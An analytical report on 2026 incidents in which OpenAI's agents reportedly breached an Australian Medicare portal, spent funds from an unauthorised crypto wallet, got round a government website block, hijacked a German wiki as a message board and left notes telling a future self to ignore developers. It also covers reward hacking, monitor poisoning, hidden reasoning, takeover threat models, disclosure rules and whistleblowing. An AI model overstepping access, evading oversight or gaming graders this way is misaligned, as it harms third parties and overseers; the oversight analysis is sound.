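OpenAI reported a later case much more quickly. On 29 September it discovered that its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website in June, including historical bushfire data that was not public. After a 48-hour review, it told the state government and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency. To do this, OpenAI's investigators needed a list of whom to call and permission to call before they had finished investigating, not a better understanding of the model.

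It is still unclear whether the agent hacked the Medicare portal in the usual sense. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site and found that its code directed visitors to an address that required no login. The agent may simply have gone to that address, although this does not explain the commands and credentials in OpenAI's later account. The agent's logs could probably settle the question, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released them when Martin wrote.

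Some evidence of the agents' other activity in Australia no longer exists. Asymmetric Security, a security firm, found that agents had used disposable email addresses to try to open accounts with several organisations, including AIHW. The addresses expired after 48 hours, and some of the data was lost with them, according to Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data* (2026). The firm therefore couldn't rule out that agents had reached sensitive data. Somebody would have had to notice the agents' behaviour within two days to save this evidence, but OpenAI took weeks. An early warning would at least have let the organisations preserve their own logs before those expired too.

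### Why the cases came to light late

A warning can come late because nobody looked at the evidence, because somebody looked and did not recognise a problem, or because somebody knew and did not pass it on. The published cases include examples of each:

| Case | When it happened | When OpenAI found it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Nobody looked for weeks; OpenAI then knew and waited |
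| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Apparently nobody looked |
| New South Wales website | June | 29 September | Apparently nobody looked |
| Hospital bed data | June | August or September | An AI grader looked and did not consistently object |

In the cryptocurrency case, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from it to complete a task. In its chain of thought, the model considered whether it had permission and then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Anyone who read this would have seen the problem, even without knowing how the model worked. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring and stopped models from reaching the live internet during tests and training.

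The hospital case is harder to prevent. An internal model got round a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, although its chain of thought contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. An AI grader then marked some of the resulting answers correct. A grader that checks only whether an answer is right will pass a right answer even if the agent broke in to get it. During training, this can do more harm than a missed warning, because the score also rewards the behaviour. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks OpenAI's agents probably learned to cheat this way.

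The clearest case of OpenAI knowing about an incident and not reporting it may be its agents' takeover of a German wiki, which they used as a message board. Safety researchers and journalists made the takeover public in early September, before OpenAI did. Collins (2026) accused OpenAI of concealment in the headline *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. Staff who saw misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developer did not intend) mainly as a research question may not have thought that the wiki's owners needed to hear about the takeover.

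OpenAI's threshold for telling people can also delay a warning. OpenAI did not notify AIHW until 24 September, two weeks after it notified Services Australia, and said that the activity at AIHW did not meet its criteria. The statistics its agents retrieved seemed to be public, and their attempts to get past the access controls had failed. But AIHW would presumably want to know about failed attempts, since a better model might soon succeed with the same approach.

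Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, independently linked OpenAI to groups of agents that had probed AIHW and two American websites in May and June. OpenAI said that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. Outside researchers could not read the agents' transcripts, but they could see traces the agents had left on public services.

### OpenAI's disclosure rules

The wiki case led OpenAI to promise a standard procedure for reporting misalignment, which it published on 16 September. OpenAI admitted that its disclosures until then had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

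Any employee may now flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment staff then review. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three tracks for disclosure. OpenAI will publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, generally complex cases involving other organisations, take longer. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, and may withhold details for legal or security reasons. If the reviewers decide against disclosing a case, employees who disagree can take the matter to senior leadership.

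OpenAI published six cases along with the rules, and some of them had harmed nobody outside the company. In one, OpenAI found 27 notes that a model in training had left telling its future self to ignore developers' messages. Publishing such cases lets other developers look for the same behaviour before it causes damage.

The procedure should help when an employee has noticed something but doesn't know whom to tell. It also makes it hard for one sceptical manager to bury a report, although the executives who received warnings about monitoring before July apparently did little about them. It can't help with an incident nobody has noticed, such as the purchase from the cryptocurrency wallet.

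The rules are also weakest for incidents like the Medicare breach. A complex case involving another organisation would normally go on the slow track, for which Fried and Sabin give no fixed number of days. Describing an open flaw publicly could help an attacker, which justifies delaying publication but not a private warning to the organisation that has the flaw. A separate deadline for private warnings would fix this, and the New South Wales case suggests that 48 hours is feasible. However, the procedure is voluntary, and OpenAI can still decide not to disclose an incident.

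### Legal deadlines and when they start

California's SB 53 allows 15 days for a report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets these deadlines for an initial report to the EU's AI Office:

| What the model helped to cause | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
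| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and the EU's time limits start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A developer that never reads its logs can therefore meet all these deadlines. The Code asks companies to look for serious incidents, but it doesn't say how soon they have to find them.

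It is doubtful that either set of rules covered the Medicare breach. SB 53 is mainly about deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and the Medicare case involved an unreleased model and an Australian website. If the rules had applied, counting from the discovery on 12 August, the five-day deadline would have fallen on 17 August and the 15-day deadline on 27 August. OpenAI sent its email two weeks after the later date. The 54 days before the discovery would not have counted.

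Both sets of deadlines depend on a company recognising an incident quickly once it has the evidence, but not on its being able to explain the incident. Under the Code, a developer should file a first report when it has good reason to suspect that its model caused the harm, send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days after that. This schedule is realistic, since Anthropic needed about six weeks to correct its first explanation of its own models' attacks. OpenAI did roughly the opposite with Medicare, disclosing nothing until it could give a detailed account.

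These reports also go to regulators. A report to California or Brussels would not have alerted Services Australia to the hole in its portal, so a company that meets its legal deadlines may still fail to warn the people affected. It needs somebody whose job is to warn them, as well as somebody who files the report.

### Records that let people reconstruct an incident

OpenAI could find the Medicare breach in August because it had kept its logs from June. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) considers what else a developer should keep. It adapts methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace the chain of causes behind an accident. It groups the causes of agent incidents into three kinds. System factors are choices the developer made, for example in training or in the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors include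 the task, the tools and the information the agent came across. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent understood its situation or decided what to do.

Each possible cause needs a record that could confirm it or rule it out. Applied to the Medicare breach, with guesses at what might have gone wrong, the method looks like this:

| Kind of cause | Possible explanation | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
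| System factor | Training had rewarded the model for getting round obstacles | Training data, scoring rules and a saved copy of the exact model |
| Contextual factor | The portal's code pointed to an address that needed no login | The agent's instructions and tools, and every request it sent and reply it got |
| Cognitive error | The agent mistook a refusal for a technical fault | The chain of thought, matched to the actions |

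Ezell and colleagues sort the necessary records into activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. An activity log can mislead on its own. In their example, a customer-service agent normally looks up a customer's orders but sometimes offers only generic advice. The agent seems careless if you read only its answers, but the record of its tools would show that the order system had limited the number of requests.

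They also cite evidence that punishing a model for thinking about cheating can teach it to hide such thoughts. An investigator who reads a harmless-looking chain of thought therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model. Most companies keep this secret, so perhaps only a few people can have all the records needed for a diagnosis.

The three categories are mostly about the agent, and they leave out much of what went wrong at OpenAI. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues describe also covers supervision and the organisation. For an AI company, that means recording who received a warning, what they decided and why, and who approved a restart. With such a record, OpenAI could say who knew about the Medicare breach between 12 August and 10 September and whether anyone suggested warning Australia sooner. People's memories of a routine decision are unreliable after a few months,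 especially if the decision turns out to be a bad one.

Developers also have to decide how long to keep their logs. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have lost the evidence of the Medicare breach before anyone looked. One of the cases it published in September dates back to October 2025, so even six months could be too short. The EU Code asks companies to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but this doesn't cover the raw logs of an incident nobody has recognised yet.

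Keeping logs for years is risky because they can contain passwords and personal data. In September OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and it had to remove user images from hosting sites, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). A company can reduce the risk by blocking agents and most staff from opening old logs, while still letting several investigators open them at short notice.

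## OpenAI's need-to-know rules and the argument for few insiders

Letting several investigators open old logs at short notice conflicts with how OpenAI has guarded its most valuable information since 2024. In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to the company, reported that OpenAI used a system called "information tenting". Only staff admitted to a project could see its code and data, and the restriction extended to conversations between teams, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

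One of these projects was o1, a model that OpenAI developed in 2024 under the code name Strawberry. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, only people with clearance could discuss it in shared office space. Some staff found the rules almost impossible to work with, and one person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing". The same person said that OpenAI later began telling more people the particular things they needed to know.

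The company also installed fingerprint scanners, kept its most sensitive technology on offline computers, and blocked internal systems from the internet unless someone approved the connection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI described this as part of a broader investment in security, not a response to a specific incident. But the work reportedly sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that OpenAI suspects was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Tenting is a poor defence against that kind of copying, known as distillation, because a rival can do it by questioning the public chatbot. It makes more sense as a defence against spies and employees who take secrets with them when they leave.

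The later, more selective version of tenting is much better for handling incidents. Before OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July 2026, a researcher could have told the responders in one sentence that Internal Model 1 had trained while the old message board existed, without explaining how the training worked. It is unknown whether tenting kept this from them, since large companies also fail to pass on plenty of unrestricted information.

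### The security case for few insiders

The most detailed case for limiting access is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues published by RAND, a US research organisation. It describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from hacking servers to bribing staff. A thief who has the weights can run the model without paying to train it and can train away its safeguards. The developer can't undo the theft, because the thief has a copy.

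The RAND report defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable hacking organisations, such as state intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations |

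Insiders appear as high as SL3 because, unlike outside hackers, they start with a valid password, know where the files are and attract no attention by opening them. McKay mentions Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom the US Justice Department charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies. Honest employees are also a risk, because an attacker who takes over their account gets the same access. Nevo and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access to them, and set up programmes for detecting insider threats.

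They also recommend securing the software through which staff use a model, so that it can't leak the weights. Thousands of employees can then use a model that only a handful could copy. People learn how a model tends to behave by using it, so a company can tightly limit access to the weights without making its staff much worse at noticing or containing an incident. The people on call need to be able to stop the model, but they don't need to be able to copy it to do that.

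Training methods are harder to protect. An employee can memorise a good idea and take it to a competitor, and no network restriction will stop that. The only reliable precaution is to withhold the idea from the employee, as tenting does. But diagnosing an incident may require that same information, as it did at Anthropic, so tenting hinders diagnosis most where it is most useful for security.

SL5 would require equipment that did not exist when RAND published its report. Nevo and colleagues call for research on hardware that would run a model while keeping its weights sealed inside. They also want developers at this level to write their own software or get it from an extremely reliable source. AI researchers use many free software packages, some of which a single volunteer maintains. Replacing them all would take many more programmers, any of whom could plant a flaw, and the new code would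 have fewer users to find its mistakes. The strictest security could therefore require more insiders, at least to write the tools.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about how much security is enough. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state agency. Even if the pessimists are right, limiting access is still useful because it keeps the weights from criminals and less capable governments. A government that steals a model also has its own reasons to keep it from terrorists.

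Insiders can also do damage without stealing anything. Suppose a developer trains an automated monitor on examples of bad behaviour, and somebody slips in a few hundred examples that label one kind of attack as harmless. The monitor will learn to ignore that attack. Strict limits on data leaving the network wouldn't help, because the saboteur only adds data. Only a few people should therefore be able to change a monitor, with a second person approving every change, even if hundreds may read its alerts.

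### How strict security slows safety research

Much safety research consists of trying things on the newest model to see how it responds. No good theory lets researchers predict the results without running the model, so people who can't use it can't do much of this work. The strictest security would limit how many people could experiment on the model and what they could do with it.

Approvals alone could take up a lot of time. A researcher whose experiments each take a day can do 20 in a month, but fewer than seven if each experiment needs two days of approval and depends on the result of the previous one. Large files of results might have to stay on the isolated network in case they reveal something about the weights, which would be especially awkward for interpretability researchers. Researchers would hear less about other teams' work and have fewer colleagues to discuss their own with.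 They might also lose the help of the newest models, which would matter more as those models get better at research.

These restrictions would also slow work on making models more capable, which someone worried about the pace of AI might welcome. But a company under commercial pressure is likely to grant exceptions first to teams whose work it can sell.

Strong security still makes sense, because a stolen model would run without its developer's monitors or on-call staff, and the original company's safety research might not protect anyone from it. But restrictions can also hinder safety researchers, which is a reason to choose them carefully. Preventing anyone from copying the weights provides a lot of protection and hinders researchers fairly little. Hiding a new model's existence from a safety researcher is less protective and may mean that nobody tests the model properly.

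### Kokotajlo's argument against developing AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks that too few people will check the most powerful systems. He made the case in 2025, in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. His argument goes roughly like this:

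1. There is a good chance that a company will build AGI before 2030.
2. The company will be able to keep it secret for some months. Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months already passed between a new capability's first appearance and its announcement. AI will also do much of the research, so fewer people will need to know.
3. The company's leaders will want to keep it secret, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competition and a shutdown.
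4. Only a few dozen people will therefore be responsible for checking that the system is safe. A similarly tiny group of executives and White House officials will decide which of their concerns to take seriously.
5. Some faults lead an AI system to stop people from noticing and correcting them. In a very capable system with wide access, a single fault of this kind could be catastrophic.
6. Hurried, largely automated development will probably produce at least a few such faults, and the people in charge will probably fail to recognise them.

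He concludes that the most likely outcome is that a system more capable than humans will have the wrong goals and the people running it will believe its goals are right. He also worries that, even if the system did exactly what its owners wanted, the few people who controlled it might use it to take over the government.

Kokotajlo compares the decisions this group would face to one in the Manhattan Project, when some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations and concluded it was safe. He expects equally serious arguments about AGI, but with fewer calculations to settle them. The officials involved would hesitate to consult outside experts because each one might leak. His guesses at the probabilities of various kinds of failure are hard to interpret because they add up to 95% and use category numbers that don't match his list.

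The argument is weakest on the size of the group. A few dozen people is not obviously too few, since three outsiders worked out most of what 1,200 agents had done in July 2026. But those three had no stake in the tests and could ask for more data when the first batch looked incomplete. People checking their own company's model before a deadline are in a worse position. OpenAI's response to the early warnings about monitoring supports Kokotajlo's claim about judgement better than his claim about the number of people, because employees had noticed the problem and their executives chose not to fix it.

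Kokotajlo's prediction of secrecy has been partly right so far. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known about Internal Model 1 before it attacked another company. But OpenAI now publishes cases of misbehaviour by unreleased models, and Anthropic has given METR's researchers laptops and desks. Kokotajlo was writing about what companies would do by default, which a public scandal may have changed.

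### Ten thousand outside checkers

To prevent secret development, Kokotajlo would like chief executives to publicly rule it out and governments to require regular reports. Once a model reached a certain score on agreed tests, its developer would have to publish the best results of all its internal models. The developer would give at least 10,000 outside researchers heavily monitored access to every model it was using internally. It would also publish a safety case (a documented argument that its systems are not endangering the public) and let employees criticise it online without asking permission.

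This would be much more open than any company is today, but it wouldn't give anyone the weights. The outside researchers would query the models through the developer's servers, as customers do. Kokotajlo and RAND disagree less than the titles of their work suggest, because a company could keep the weights on a few guarded machines and still let thousands of people look for faults in the model.

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He now believes they are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government will learn about any progress by spying. He again cites the Manhattan Project, which was better at keeping secrets from Congress than from Stalin.

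Several readers disagreed with *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. One argued that published results, access to the models and talkative employees would show competitors which research to pursue, help them raise money and let them distil the models. Another replied that people in the industry and their investors already mostly know what is going on, whereas the wider public needs credible information before it can respond. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much openness would speed up the competition, and neither could quantify it.

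Readers also worried about misuse. Safety researchers sometimes need a version of a model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and a monitor can't easily tell whether someone has a good reason for asking. The suggested remedy was to limit how much each researcher could use the model and have people review roughly one in a thousand transcripts with AI help. The reader who raised the problem accepted that this would allow good monitoring.

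A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* doubted that a secret leap was likely. They expected steady acceleration with a lot of competition, which would make it hard for an isolated developer to pull far ahead unnoticed. If so, the secret period might be short, but even a few months would be long enough for an incident, since the attack on Hugging Face took less than three days.

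One reader also objected that whoever chooses the system's goals will have the final say, however many people are watching. Kokotajlo admits that the same tiny group would still make the decisions under his proposals, but he hopes they would hear from a wider range of people first and that abuses would be harder to hide.

He estimates that ten thousand researchers would multiply the number of people looking for faults by between ten and a thousand. But the July incident suggests that they might still have missed the fault that mattered. The agents misbehaved in a particular test network, where they could write to a package server and their tasks were often impossible. An outside researcher chatting with the same model would not have seen any of that without the transcripts. A few outsiders with complete records may well do more to prevent incidents than thousands who can only use the model.

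### What ten worried employees could do

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagines a developer that occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take it seriously. Only ten of its employees do, and they have little political influence. They can continue their work only as long as allowing it is less trouble for the company than firing them.

Shlegeris thinks these ten could gather concrete evidence of danger to persuade their colleagues, put some safety measures in place, and do their own research. Anything they introduced would have to use little computing power, because they might have only about 3% of the company's total. It also couldn't make other people's work harder, or managers would reverse it. Safety researchers at other companies or independent organisations could help by developing methods that the ten could easily adopt. Within these limits,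 Shlegeris believes ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk.

Commenters thought this was too optimistic. One said that almost no useful safety measure leaves everyone else's work unchanged, except perhaps checking records of how staff used the models, and that even asking a busy colleague for information is a burden. They also suggested that ten people in a research staff of a thousand would get about 0.3% of the computing power, though that might still be enough for useful work. Another thought that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its former superalignment team, which was meant to work on controlling much smarter AI, and that OpenAI had broken even that promise. Shlegeris accepted that some of the ten would need unusual persistence and political skill.

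Another comment explains how internal barriers could defeat the group. If the company keeps information within separate teams, the ten can't inspect risky work and have to find someone on each team to do it. The company may also decide that people who worry about AI risk cause trouble, and stop hiring them. Or its leaders may run the most advanced project with a tiny trusted staff and a lot of AI help, and the ten might not know it exists.

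Someone who had worked at Google replied to this comment that poor communication is normal in any fast-moving organisation with more than a thousand people, and that companies have to work hard to avoid it. OpenAI's July incident fits that view, since news of the message board never got from the on-call staff to the leaders of the response. Relaxing the need-to-know rules would not have fixed this if nobody had thought to pass the message on. But tenting makes such mistakes harder to correct, because people who don't know a project exists can't ask about it.

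Ten people who are allowed to look at any project could achieve much more than ten who can look only at their own. A company could give a small safety team standing access to every restricted project and keep a record of what they open. This would slightly increase the risk of a leak, but someone outside each project would always know about it.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Three OpenAI employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, lost their jobs shortly before 1 October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal first reported the news. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

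OpenAI said that three employees it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reported that some of the violations concerned work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Information Age cited a BBC report that some of the information concerned an outside organisation's analysis of OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not publicly name the organisation.

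On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each also posted a separate account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She later opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive "within minutes", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

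Balesni had been working with other companies to keep models monitorable, so that people can still follow what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. According to the letter, Balesni kept managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter also denies that the three leaked concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information, which had published an article on the subject on 1 September.

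OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a post quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had disclosed and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. A spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that was not limited to sharing information with an evaluation group. But OpenAI did not say which policies the three had broken or what information they had mishandled, and Bot Mutiny found no report of an outside review of either side's account.

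All three had recently written about AI risk in public. Balesni had put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 10%. Korbak had written on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The timing looks bad for the company, but many AI researchers were posting similar things that month, so it proves little. Neither side has published enough to settle the dispute. Korbak may have shared something he was not supposed to while believing that it was part of his job.

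The letter says OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, which the letter calls unprecedented. If so, the person who answered METR's questions had to guess what he could say. OpenAI calls the policies clear but has not published them. It could give any employee it assigns to outside investigators a list of what must stay confidential, like the one in Anthropic's agreement with METR, and the name of someone who can decide doubtful cases the same day.

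If Wang's account is right, her case shows an ordinary weakness of need-to-know rules. A manager gives an employee access for a task, and nobody removes it when the task ends. Access that expires automatically would have protected both her and the executive.

The letter also says that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The three have an interest in making this claim, and nobody has surveyed OpenAI's staff. But it is plausible, because employees who don't know what their colleagues were dismissed for will probably avoid anything that might have been the reason. The outside investigators got nearly complete transcripts only by questioning OpenAI's researchers, who would have answered far fewer questions in six days if they had cleared every answer with a lawyer.

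The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end or restrict METR's work. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to keep its models monitorable, and to let safety researchers talk openly with colleagues elsewhere. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, and The Information reported at the time that it was unclear what they had leaked. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner later said he had written a memo arguing that foreign spies could steal OpenAI's secrets too easily, and that the personnel department gave him an official warning for sharing it with the board. This is one side's account, but the case is odd because he had complained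 that the company's security was too weak.

### Whom an employee may tell

An employee who sees something dangerous can normally report it inside the company first. OpenAI has had an anonymous "integrity hotline" since at least June 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), as well as a Safety and Security Committee on its board. Since September 2026, any employee may also flag a suspected case of misalignment for review. The board may be a better audience than the managers, because its directors have a duty that a manager with a release date to meet does not. When California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they required the directors to consider only the company's mission in decisions about safety and security, and to ignore shareholders' profits, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) explains.

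California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for giving information to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the reported problem. Developers also may not use contracts or company policies to forbid these disclosures. The protection applies when the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

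Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. They must send whoever made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports at least quarterly with their officers and directors, except those accused in the report. If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

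But the law leaves large gaps. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A responder on call would probably qualify, but a programmer who notices an agent doing something strange might not. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Few people who saw agents leaving each other notes on a package server in May 2026 would have thought the behavior met that standard, although it came before the most serious incident OpenAI has disclosed.

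SB 53's list of people whom an employee may tell does not include METR, journalists or the owners of a hacked website. The law was therefore not designed for a case like Korbak's, in which an employee says he was talking to outside investigators as part of his job. Federal trade secret law would not have helped him much either, because it lets people give secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not to outside evaluators.

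In 2024 a group of current and former AI company employees had asked for something broader in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which appears in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed, though they accepted that staff should avoid releasing trade secrets unnecessarily. SB 53 covers raising concerns with the board and regulators, but not with an independent organisation.

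Senators asked OpenAI to describe its whistleblower channels and its policies against retaliation in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office. At the end of October 2026, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). When TechCrunch asked that month how OpenAI protects employees who raise safety concerns, the company did not answer directly.

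People outside the company who find a fault may have broken the system's terms of use by testing it. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose borrowing from software security, where companies often invite outsiders to report flaws and promise not to sue those who follow the rules. AI developers would make the same promise to people who test their models in good faith. Testers would fill in a standard report saying what the flaw is, how to reproduce it and which systems it may affect. A central body would pass the report to every developer whose models might have the same flaw, since a trick that works on one company's model often works on another's.

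Employees could use a similar form. For example, an OpenAI researcher might have reported in May 2026 that agents could use the package server to leave one another messages and reach the internet, and that disconnecting it would stop both. An attacker could have used the report until somebody fixed the server, so OpenAI would have had to limit it to a small group at first. But the report would have revealed nothing about how OpenAI trains its models, and the on-call staff could have read it before the alert on 27 June.

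## Calculating how many informed people a lab needs

Some knowledge, unlike a warning about a package server, is not safe to share with everyone on call, because each extra person who has it makes a leak a little more likely. A lab can use fairly simple arithmetic to weigh this risk against the risk that nobody who understands the problem is available. Every input below is illustrative and most are guesses, so the totals are not recommendations and are more useful for finding out which inputs matter.

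| Input | Starting value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People needed for a round-the-clock rota | 8 | Google's rule |
| a, the chance that an informed person can respond within 30 minutes | 0.3 | Guess |
| p, the chance that an informed person leaks in a given year | 0.1% | Guess |
| q, the number of incidents a year that need an urgent response | 1 | Guess |
| C_I, the cost of an incident that nobody handles in time | Same as C_L | Guess |
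| C_L, the cost of a leak | Same as C_I | Guess |

### Eight people for each specialism

In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI writes that responding to misbehaving agents can require people from four specialist teams: alignment, safety, security and post-training. Post-training covers the later stages of training, which shape how a model behaves. If each team has its own rota of eight people, the lab needs 4 × 8 = 32 people.

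If everyone learns two specialisms, 16 people can fill all four rotas, but only if each is on call for both specialisms at once. Separate shifts would put each person on call half the time, which is twice Google's limit. With combined shifts, one person has to do two jobs when an incident needs both specialisms.

### The chance of reaching someone

A lab may have no rota for some kinds of knowledge. If only a few researchers know an unreleased model well, the responders have to phone them one after another and hope that somebody answers. Say each informed person can respond within 30 minutes, the time OpenAI's new rule gives staff to rule out a false alarm, with probability a = 0.3. The chance that one person can't respond is 0.7, and if people's absences are independent, the chance that none of n people can is 0.7 multiplied by itself n times. So:

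chance of reaching at least one person = 1 − (1 − a)^n

| Informed people per specialism | Chance of reaching one in a given specialism | Chance of reaching one in all four |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 94% | 79% |
| 13 | 99.0% | 96% |
| 17 | 99.8% | 99.1% |

A lab needs at least 13 people to have a 99% chance of covering one specialism. If an incident needs all four, one missing specialism can hold up the response, so a 99% chance of covering them all takes 17 people in each, or 68 in all. A lab could reduce this by grouping the specialisms into two pairs and teaching each person both specialisms in one pair. It would then need 15 people per pair, or 30 in all.

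These numbers are high because off-duty people are hard to reach. If two people are on call and each answers in time 90% of the time, the chance that at least one does is also 99%, since 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. Keeping two people on call takes a rota of eight, which is still fewer than 13. To reach 99% for all four specialisms at once, each person on call would have to answer in time 95% of the time, and the lab would then need 32 people instead of 68.

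There is little evidence about real response rates. Google doesn't report how often its engineers meet their response targets, but Great Circle (2018) describes how those targets restrict what engineers can do while on duty. On 30-minute duty, an engineer can go to dinner or the cinema with a laptop, while on five-minute duty they can leave home for about as long as it takes to move the laundry. Engineers who accept these restrictions presumably answer far more than 30% of their alerts.

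Google paid staff 33% of their normal pay for time on 30-minute duty outside working hours, and 66% for five-minute duty. A week has 128 hours outside a 40-hour working week, so keeping one person on 30-minute duty for all of them would cost about 42 hours' pay, or roughly one extra salary. Paying two extra salaries seems reasonable if it means five fewer people have to be told a valuable secret.

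### The chance of a leak

If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among n people that year is 1 − 0.999^n. That is about 3% for 32 people, 6.6% for 68 and 63% for 1,000.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar formula to work out how long a large group could keep a secret. Grimes took three secrets that insiders had exposed, assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least half by then, and solved for the leak rate:

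| Secret | People involved, at most | Years until exposure | Leaks per person per year, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| The PRISM surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic methods at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.02% |

The highest of these rates is only a quarter of the 0.1% used here. But Grimes deliberately chose large headcounts, which make each person seem less likely to leak. The 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's whole staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. If only 300 people knew, the rate would be 0.04%.

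Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* objects that Grimes had only three cases, guessed the headcounts, and left out every secret that nobody has exposed. The objection is right, and including those secrets would lower the estimates. People who expose what they see as wrongdoing also have different motives from people who sell trade secrets.

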